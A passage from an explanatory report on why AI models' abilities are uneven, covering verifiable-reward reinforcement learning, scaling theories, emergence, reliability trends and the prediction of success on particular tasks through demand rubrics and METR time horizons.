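Each change needs a control, because any rewording might help by chance. Li and colleagues add an irrelevant clause of the same length and check that it makes no difference. For a distracting detail, removing the constraint, as in their couch and lamp example, is also a useful way to test whether the answer changes when it should.

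Suppose a model keeps giving the wrong colors for the third letters on the neon sign. If it succeeds once someone types out every letter with its color, it was misreading the picture. If it still fails but gets the first letters right, it probably has trouble applying the rule to an unusual position. If none of the changes helps, the model may never have learned the fact or skill. Calderon and colleagues' test can check whether it learned a fact by giving it a passage that contains the fact, cut off just before the answer, and seeing whether it can finish the sentence.

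## Why are the greatest strengths in mathematics and programming?

The usual explanation for models' strength in mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers and correct ones are rewarded. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this method the key driver behind reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, report that the leading companies now focus on giving reinforcement learning more computing power.

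### How the training works

In GRPO, a common version of the method, the model first generates a group of answers to one problem. A program then gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In mathematics it compares the final answer with a known one, and in programming it runs tests on the code. Next, the training software compares each answer with the rest of its group:

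advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Finally, it adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose a model tries 17 × 24 eight times and gets 408, the right answer, twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. A right answer counts three times as much as a wrong one because right answers are rarer. Later, when the model gets seven out of eight right, each right answer has an advantage of only 0.38, and the one wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65.

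If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will produce a right answer in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. The method therefore works best on problems the model can already solve some of the time.

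The reward also doesn't depend on how the model reached its answer. A faulty argument that ends in 408 gets the same reward as a sound one, so training can reinforce the kind of faulty reasoning that Sun and colleagues found models failing to spot.

### Checkable tasks and valuable tasks

Karpathy argues that models improve fastest on tasks whose results can be checked automatically. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he says that to practice a task, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently, and have each attempt scored automatically. Mathematics and code meet all three conditions. Planning a wedding meets none of them, because nobody can repeat the same wedding many times or score it automatically. On tasks like this, Karpathy says, models depend on imitating people or generalizing from what they learned elsewhere.

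Another explanation is that companies spend the most on data and training environments for the domains they consider valuable. Both explanations could be true, and a summary of a 2026 talk by Karpathy, reposted by xskill, treats the attention a domain gets in training as a second factor.

Some of the weaknesses described earlier suggest that a model doesn't become good at a task just because the results are easy to check. A program can check every move in Chinese chess and restart the game any number of times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on most of its attempts. The elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues collected are also easy to check. Someone still has to decide that a task is worth practicing and build the training for it.

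Commercial value alone doesn't explain why models are strongest in mathematics and programming. Companies would presumably also pay well for better writing and consulting, but The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports smaller gains in those areas. It also reports that a rumored "universal verifier" from OpenAI, which would extend verifier-based training to every domain, had not appeared. Part of the difference may be due to measurement, because progress is harder to see in a domain without a clear score.

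Programming can't show whether economic value or ease of checking matters more, because it has both. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing, says that training environments spread first in coding and computer use because those domains combine high economic value with fairly clean checks. Mathematics is a better test. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has little direct commercial value, which favors Karpathy's argument, although the publicity would be valuable.

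### New abilities or more dependable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more consistent on problems they could already solve. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare models before and after training. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get hundreds of attempts. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model, on 821 hard mathematics problems they kept out of its training.

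| | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve at all. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, and in programming and visual reasoning. One base model solved 23 of 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in at least one attempt. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

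On another test, training increased the share of problems that a model almost always solved and the share it never solved, and reduced the share in between. Its failures became less like Model A's random errors and more like Model B's fixed weak spots.

One objection is that base models get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even random guesses would often hit the right one within 1,000 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a success only when the reasoning is also correct, and reports that by this measure training helps at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the solutions to some of the hardest questions. On one set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 questions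 it got right, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The sample is small, but they also saw the pattern in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

Another reply is that the training was too short and too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues argued that longer training on more varied tasks does extend what a model can solve, particularly where the base model was weak. The reference model limits how far the trained model can drift, and their method periodically resets it.

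Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested the released ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the models up to 16,384 attempts at each of 3,404 questions. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the first version got 28% right in one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model reached 40% and the first version 30%.

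Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model solves a question once in 4,096 tries on average, all 4,096 attempts will fail about 37% of the time. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses. ProRL's claim still holds in places. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, and 39 of the second version's 48 new successes were outside mathematics.

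Studies from 2026 mostly find that standard training adds little. Cai and colleagues found that it lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points across five models. Results varied widely between models. On one AIME exam, a Llama model fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, while Qwen3-8B rose from 23.3% to 36.7%. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report from practitioners, a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the trained model solved 19. The team therefore canceled a longer training run, though it had not tried ProRL's recipe.

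Cai and colleagues got better results by adding help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average. The improvement may come largely from the teacher, because Yue and colleagues had found that training a model on a stronger model's solutions extends what it can solve.

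### Building long solutions from short steps

When a model becomes more reliable at individual steps, it can solve problems that previously seemed out of reach. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five steps. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will solve the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If its accuracy on each step rises to 70%, it will solve the problem about 17% of the time.

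Wang and colleagues consider this a new ability because they count a problem as unsolvable if the model's success rate on it is below about 2.3%. But a model with a 0.24% success rate on a problem has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many attempts people allow before they say a model can't do something.

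Wang and colleagues tested this idea by training models only on single operations in invented algebraic systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. Success on the longer problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some skills, including some single operations. The researchers attribute this to the training objective, which rewards average performance, so training can improve a common skill while making a rare one worse.

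Practicing steps separately may not prepare a model to chain them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) used tasks such as inserting numbers into a list and deleting them. Models that had practiced only single operations learned to combine them less well than models that had practiced combinations. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of linked problems raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. But *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning produced new combinations only when the model had already mastered the separate skills.

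Studies of models' internals have not settled whether training adds new abilities or makes models use existing ones more often. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes which answers a model gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were near zero early in training and became active later. The paper interprets these features as evidence of new behavior, but they could also be features that the base model had and rarely used, which would look much the same.

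All of this evidence comes from open models that are much smaller than the leading ones. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train for longer, on tasks they don't disclose, and don't release their base models for comparison. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the base version of Claude could have produced any part of the Riemann proof, given enough attempts.

### Does practice carry over to other tasks?

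Capabilities would not need to be so uneven if practice on checkable problems improved everything else. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) by training the same four-billion-parameter model in several ways, each with 5,000 prompts. In one version, a program checked answers to mathematics problems. In another, a reward model trained to predict people's preferences scored responses to open-ended conversations. The last two columns show how often another language model preferred each version's responses to an older model's.

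| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 26.5% | 4.3% |
| Checked mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 64.2% | 29.9% |
| Scored conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 61.2% |

Practicing mathematics improved the model's conversation, but much less than practicing conversation did. The base model was so poor at conversation that almost any training in giving orderly answers might have improved it. The gap between the two methods remained on Arena-Hard after Yin and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting, so longer or better formatted responses do not fully explain it.

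More surprisingly, conversation practice improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics practice did, without any program checking the answers. This suggests that short training mostly brings out skills the base model already has. It doesn't show that a reward model could replace automatic checks in the much longer training behind the leading models. Even in this experiment, the model trained on checked mathematics scored 14.3% on the hardest competition problems, compared with 11.7% for the model trained on conversation.

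Skills also carry over between checkable domains. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved a model's algebra by 21.8%. The benefit can depend on which domain the model trains on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated guaranteed minimum accuracies. Training on mathematics raised the minimum for programming, database queries and general reasoning, but training on database queries lowered it for mathematics.

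The evidence for writing is weaker. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, which was strong at creative writing even though most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning tasks. But the model also had other training, so the cause of the improvement is unclear from this example.

### Training as a limited budget

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, try to turn the idea that models improve where training pushes them into a mathematical theory. They treat each training step as a limited amount of "energy" that is divided among abilities. The share that goes to ability i is

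Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, g⟩|

Here Cᵢ is the model's score on ability i, and ∇Cᵢ is the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that score fastest. The gradient g determines the direction of the training step, and the angle brackets measure how closely the two directions line up. The theory defines jaggedness as the variance in total gain across abilities, so unlike Morris and colleagues' index, it doesn't compare the model with people.

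Shu and Wei assume that scores change smoothly as the parameters change, and that no training step pushes any ability in the wrong direction. They also assume that an ability's gain from a step stays between two fixed multiples of its energy, which is its share times the size of the step. They claim to prove from this that if abilities receive unequal energy over all of training, their gains must differ by at least a certain amount, apart from a small error.

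The proof has a gap. It treats a minimum for each gain as if it were a minimum for the differences between gains. Two training steps of equal size give a counterexample.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Gain per unit of share | Gain for A | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Step 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Total | 1.15 | 0.85 | | 1.5 | 1.5 |

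Ability A receives more energy overall, but both abilities gain 1.5, so the jaggedness is zero. The result does hold if the gain per unit of share is constant, but then it is not very informative, because the shares are calculated from the same quantity that approximates the gains.

A second theorem concerns trade-offs. Because the shares add up to one, a larger share for one ability lowers the minimum gain that the theory guarantees the others. Their actual gain may not fall, and Shu and Wei acknowledge that abilities can help each other. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, replacing half of the mathematics prompts with conversations, while using the same reward model, raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.3% to 54.0% and left the MATH500 score almost unchanged (78.6% compared with 78.8%).

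The assumption that training never harms an ability is also doubtful, because Wang and colleagues' models lost some skills. Shu and Wei report no experiments, but they offer five predictions. One is that the distribution of energy early in training should predict later jaggedness better than the number of parameters does. Researchers could test this on a small model by recording each ability's share of the energy throughout training. They would first have to choose the abilities and a scoring scale for each, because scoring one ability out of 100 instead of out of 1 would change both its share and the measured jaggedness.

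## Do larger models become more even?

Larger models generally make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't necessarily make them more even. If a model halves its error rate on every kind of task, its worst error rate is still the same multiple of its average. The fall in J between the two Gemini models doesn't settle the question, because almost any progress would have lowered it. Theories also differ on what models gain from size. In one theory, all weak spots become less severe, while in another they disappear one at a time and the rest stay as severe as before.

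### Known points and the gaps between them

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans imagines every possible task as a point on a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the correct answers at some points, which lie scattered at random. For a task between two known points, it estimates the answer by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the other. The true answer follows a random walk, so the estimate is least reliable in the middle of a gap. If a task is a distance a from the known point on one side and b from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

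error = ab / (a + b)

In the middle of a gap of length 2 this is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2. The average over a whole gap is one sixth of its length.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate. The average span is 5 meters, but someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span they experience is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A benchmark with one question from each gap would give short and long gaps equal weight, and so make the model look better than it does to its users.

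If there are on average λ known points per unit of length, the mean gap is 1/λ, but the mean gap around a randomly chosen task is twice as long, at 2/λ. For other arrangements of the points, the formula is

mean experienced gap = (1 + CV²) / λ

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. It is 1 for randomly scattered points and 0.6 for the bridge, which gives 5 × 1.36 = 6.8 meters again.

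Gans treats a larger model as one with more known points. Doubling the number of pylons halves the spans from 2 and 8 meters to 1 and 4. The average falls to 2.5 meters and the experienced average to 3.4, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on long spans. Density doesn't change the relative unevenness of randomly scattered points either, because their CV is always 1. Gans suggests this is one reason surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

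That explanation is weaker than it looks, because people usually care whether an error is too large for their purpose, regardless of how it compares with the model's average. If points are scattered randomly with density λ, the chance that a task falls in a gap longer than g is (1 + λg)e^(−λg). When g is four times the original mean gap, doubling the density cuts this chance from 9.2% to 0.3%. Tasks in such gaps become 30 times rarer, while the average error only halves. Judged by a fixed error threshold, Gans's larger model therefore has far fewer serious failures.

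Adding known points in the long gaps would help even more. Gans shows that splitting a gap in half reduces the average error in proportion to the square of the gap's length. One extra pylon in the middle of every long span would lower the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6 meters, while the same number in the short spans would lower it only to 6.6 meters.

Gans also considers models that reason before they answer, treating the reasoning as a second, imperfect estimate of the answer. If the first estimate has error v and the second has error s, the combined error is vs / (v + s). With s = 1, reasoning reduces an error of 8 on a harder task to 0.89 and an error of 0.5 on an easier one to 0.33, so the ratio between them falls from 16 to less than 3. The formula holds only if the two estimates are independent, which they aren't when a model reasons from a misread picture.

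### Do people ask where data is thin?

The inspection paradox also depends on tasks falling evenly along the line. If people ask mostly about subjects with plenty of data, where the bridge's spans are short, the effect weakens and can even reverse.

| Questions per meter on short spans, relative to long spans | Share of questions on long spans | Average span experienced |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 6.8 meters |
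| 4 times as many | 50% | 5 meters |
| 16 times as many | 20% | 3.2 meters |

People probably ask more about well-covered subjects, since they tend to write about what they are curious about. But they may also turn to a model for things they can't easily look up. Gans acknowledges that a model looks better when the tasks come from areas with dense data. He also notes that the density of known points varies in practice, so some areas could stay hard even for a very large model. His paper is purely theoretical, so researchers would need to compare what people ask with what the training data contains to find out which case is closer to reality.

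### Easy tasks in older models

The best-known experiment on size and reliability is now mainly of historical interest. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the latest of them from 2023. The tasks covered addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical jobs such as reformatting text, with each question phrased in 15 ways. The researchers used a survey to rate each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how many people would be expected to fail it. For example, unscrambling "efe" rates 18 and "acknowledgements" 97.

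Larger models and those trained more to follow instructions got more answers right, and all models did worse as difficulty increased. But even on easy questions, models could almost never be trusted completely. The main exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard questions. Tokenization may explain some of the failures on short anagrams, so these questions were probably harder for models than for people.

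Zhou and colleagues also separated wrong answers from avoidant ones, in which the model gave no answer. Avoidance fell sharply in the later models and almost disappeared in GPT-4, while wrong answers became more common. Suppose an early model gets 30% of questions right, avoids 50% and gets 20% wrong, and a later one gets 60% right, avoids 2% and gets 38% wrong. The later model is twice as accurate, but it also gives almost twice as many wrong answers, and its failures are harder to notice because it almost always gives an answer.

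Much of the early models' avoidance consisted of text that nobody could interpret as an answer, because those models had learned only to continue text. This kind of failure is easy to notice, but it isn't caution. Avoidance also didn't increase reliably with difficulty, as it would if the models could identify which questions were too hard for them.

Both size and later training contributed to the change. In pairs of LLaMA and BLOOM models with the same pretraining, the versions with later training avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Among models without later training, wrong answers also became more common as training compute increased. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers penalized answers that sounded uncertain, and that larger training sets may contain more difficult examples.

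Later training made answers more consistent across phrasings, but in some areas they still varied with the phrasing at every level of difficulty. In a second survey, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct, except on easy additions and many of the anagrams, so people couldn't make up for the errors by checking the answers.

### What has changed since

Zhou and colleagues had not tested reasoning models, but in an online follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected similar failures from four newer models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. O1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". It also sometimes spent more than 100 seconds on a hard question before giving a wrong answer. The researchers picked these examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

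Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on later reasoning models, but smaller studies suggest that the strongest models have become more even across difficulty levels. *EngTrace* (2025, since revised to include models from 2026) tested 11 models on engineering problems. All did worse on advanced problems than on easy ones, by 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points. By the study's preferred statistical test, only the gap for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, was clearly larger than chance would produce. On problems with at least six steps, the five lowest-ranked models scored zero on 10 to 25% of responses, compared with at most 6% for the top five.

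Some leading models still do badly on some easy problems. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the top models owed their high averages mostly to the easy types of problem. But on one easy type, working through a network of dependencies in the right order, o3 had no trouble while Grok-4 scored only 60%. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models sometimes made their first mistake earlier in a large version of a puzzle than in a smaller one, although other researchers have disputed the paper's conclusions.

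Larger models are not always more consistent, either. In *Are LLMs reliable?* (2025), smaller models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral varied less between attempts at writing clinical notes than larger models from the same company. The larger models were more often correct, except Mistral's. Two of the smallest Llama models produced the same note every time, though this doesn't help if the note is wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, a test of 12 models for marking medical assessments, several models were flawless in some runs and failed completely in others.

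Stronger models seem to cope better with changes in wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that covers close variants of each prompt. On instructions about the number of words to write, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88%, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40%. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's size, and the two models were trained differently, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to size.

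### Skills learned one at a time

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, but particular abilities can seem to appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues try to explain both patterns in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023).

They propose that knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, called quanta, and that a model has either learned a unit or not. Models learn the most useful units first. The chance that a prediction needs the k-th most useful unit follows a power law:

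pₖ ∝ k^−(α + 1)

With α = 0.4, models need the 100th unit about 2.6 times as often as the 200th. If each prediction depends on one unit, and every unit lowers the loss by the same amount when a prediction needs it, then a model that has learned the first n units has

avoidable loss ∝ n^−α

With α = 0.4, learning twice as many units removes about 24% of the avoidable loss. Halving that loss takes 5.7 times as many units. The curve is smooth because each new unit affects only a small share of predictions.

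If this theory is right, a larger model has fewer weak spots, but the remaining ones are no better than before. Its worst case over tasks doesn't improve, because some task always depends on a unit it hasn't learned. In Gans's model, by contrast, extra known points reduce the error on nearby tasks, so a generative model can get better at a task without mastering it.

The theory also implies that size alone may not help with rare skills, because a model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a unit and rare units have few. With α = 0.4 and a large enough model, doubling the training data lets the model learn only about 64% more units. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which builds on the theory, points out that repeating the same text doesn't create new rare skills. A bigger model trained on the same data could therefore have much the same gaps as a smaller one.

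Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to compute whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks came up much more often than others, following the power law. The networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly.

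The results for language models fit the theory less well. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens, loss dropped abruptly at a particular model size, as the theory predicts. On most, it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting these tokens depends on several units, much as many genes affect a person's height. That could be right, but the theory can then account for both sudden and gradual improvement, which makes it hard to test from these curves.

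According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the theory accurately predicts how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with the number of training steps. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law from a different assumption, about the barriers a network must overcome as it learns. A smooth loss curve is therefore not strong evidence that skills come in units with power-law frequencies.

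### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialized coding as examples. On such tasks, models do no better than random guessing until they reach a certain size, and then do much better.

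Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in 2023 that the jump often comes from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) explains that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with the same independent chance of being right, and the answer counts only if all ten are right.

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
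|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, and will then appear to lack the ability entirely.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that Schaeffer and colleagues found no emergence with most of the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language model tests. But the survey describes their threshold for emergence as very strict and disputes their claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under a different metric.

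Scoring can't explain every sudden gain. Loss is a continuous measure, yet Michaud and colleagues found tokens on which it dropped sharply. But they chose these tokens as extreme examples and had only seven model sizes, so some of the drops might look gradual with more sizes in between. *Evidence of Phase Transitions* also reports abrupt changes, measured inside small models. Schaeffer and colleagues had accepted that some jumps might be real.

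For users, a jump in the share of fully correct answers matters even if the underlying progress was smooth. An accountant has no use for a ten-digit total with one wrong digit. But a developer who tracks how often the model gets each digit right could see the improvement coming long before the totals are correct.

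## Can success on a particular task be predicted?

A model's average score on a benchmark gives the same prediction for the easiest question as for the hardest. Predicting success on a particular task more accurately requires information about the task itself, which trends in scores as models grow don't provide. Researchers have tried predicting success from the abilities a task demands, the time it takes a person, and the model's own estimate of whether it will succeed.

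### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics for rating how demanding a task is. Each rubric runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need to do it. A separate percentage gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

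For example, a story about a girl who doesn't know that someone has moved her marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings on a sample agreed well with the consensus of five people; the average rank correlation was 0.86.

A model's ability on one of these scales is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To find it, Zhou and colleagues keep only the instances on which no other demand is higher, calculate the success rate at each level, and fit an S-shaped curve to those rates. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it usually succeeds at level 3 and fails more than half the time at level 5. Its average accuracy on the instances used for that estimate was 62%. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would lower the average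 to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands gives a prediction and a reason for it. Suppose there are only four scales, a model's abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, despite its high ability on the third scale, because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model is only at level 2.

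Zhou and colleagues produced such profiles for 15 models, the newest of which were o1 and small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Larger models had more knowledge. Reasoning models were better at logic, working with quantities, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 instances tested the last. The profiles also showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers intended. One set of civil service questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also demanded considerable ability in several other areas, so a low score could have causes other than poor logical reasoning.

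The study appeared as a preprint in March 2025. *Nature* published it on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

### How well do assessors work?

An assessor is a separate predictor that estimates, before a model runs, whether the model will succeed on an instance. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 demand ratings and the guessing percentage. They compared these forests with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest given an average of the question's word vectors, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success.

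They measured discrimination and calibration error. Discrimination is the chance that the assessor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. If a model succeeds on 75% of the instances to which the assessor gave about an 80% chance of success, the gap for that group is about 0.05. The table shows discrimination, with calibration error in brackets, averaged over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

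| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
| Word vectors | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model discriminates as well as the demand ratings, but training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 4 seconds on a laptop processor for the random forest. The demand ratings are clearly better under distribution shift. When the researchers held back whole benchmarks, predictions from the word vectors were slightly worse than guessing. Certain words had probably indicated which benchmark a question came from, and therefore how hard it was, which doesn't help with a benchmark that wasn't in the assessor's training data.

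The comparison favors the demand ratings in one respect, because they come from GPT-4o, a much stronger model than either baseline used. Some of their advantage may come from having GPT-4o read the question, rather than from the scales it uses to rate it. A stricter test would also ask GPT-4o directly how likely each model is to succeed.

Predictions on new benchmarks were worse for the reasoning models. For GPT-4o, discrimination fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think this is partly because the battery has too few instances hard enough for the strongest models to fail. If so, the problem will be worse for late-2026 models, unless somebody adds harder instances and extends the scales beyond 5. The rubrics also cover only text, so they can't yet predict the visual errors that dominate Humanity's First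 Exam.

### Predicting from the time a task takes people

A simpler approach uses only the time a task takes a person. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, uses this to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, and METR's current suite has 228, mostly in software engineering.

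METR pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each model makes about eight attempts at every task (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure). METR then fits a curve to the results:

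chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. The horizon measures how much human work a model can replace, not how long the model can keep working, and models usually finish much faster than people.

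Time horizons have grown quickly, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, the last model on its plot, added in May 2026. It also states that values above 16 hours are unreliable because the task suite has too few long tasks.

Estimates of shorter horizons are also imprecise. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the data took people between one and four hours.

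A horizon for software is also a poor predictor of performance on other work. Horizons were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, which METR attributes partly to poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On another software benchmark, the price paid for a job, which should reflect how long it takes, didn't correlate with the model's success.

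Within METR's own suite, human time is least informative for short tasks. METR assumed that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve instead, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Whether a task takes a person 3 minutes or 20 should therefore hardly change the prediction, although the difference between 30 minutes and 5 hours matters a great deal.

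### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a model has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, counted in human time. A long task is then a chain of short ones, and a single failure anywhere ruins the whole. If h is again the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

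chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

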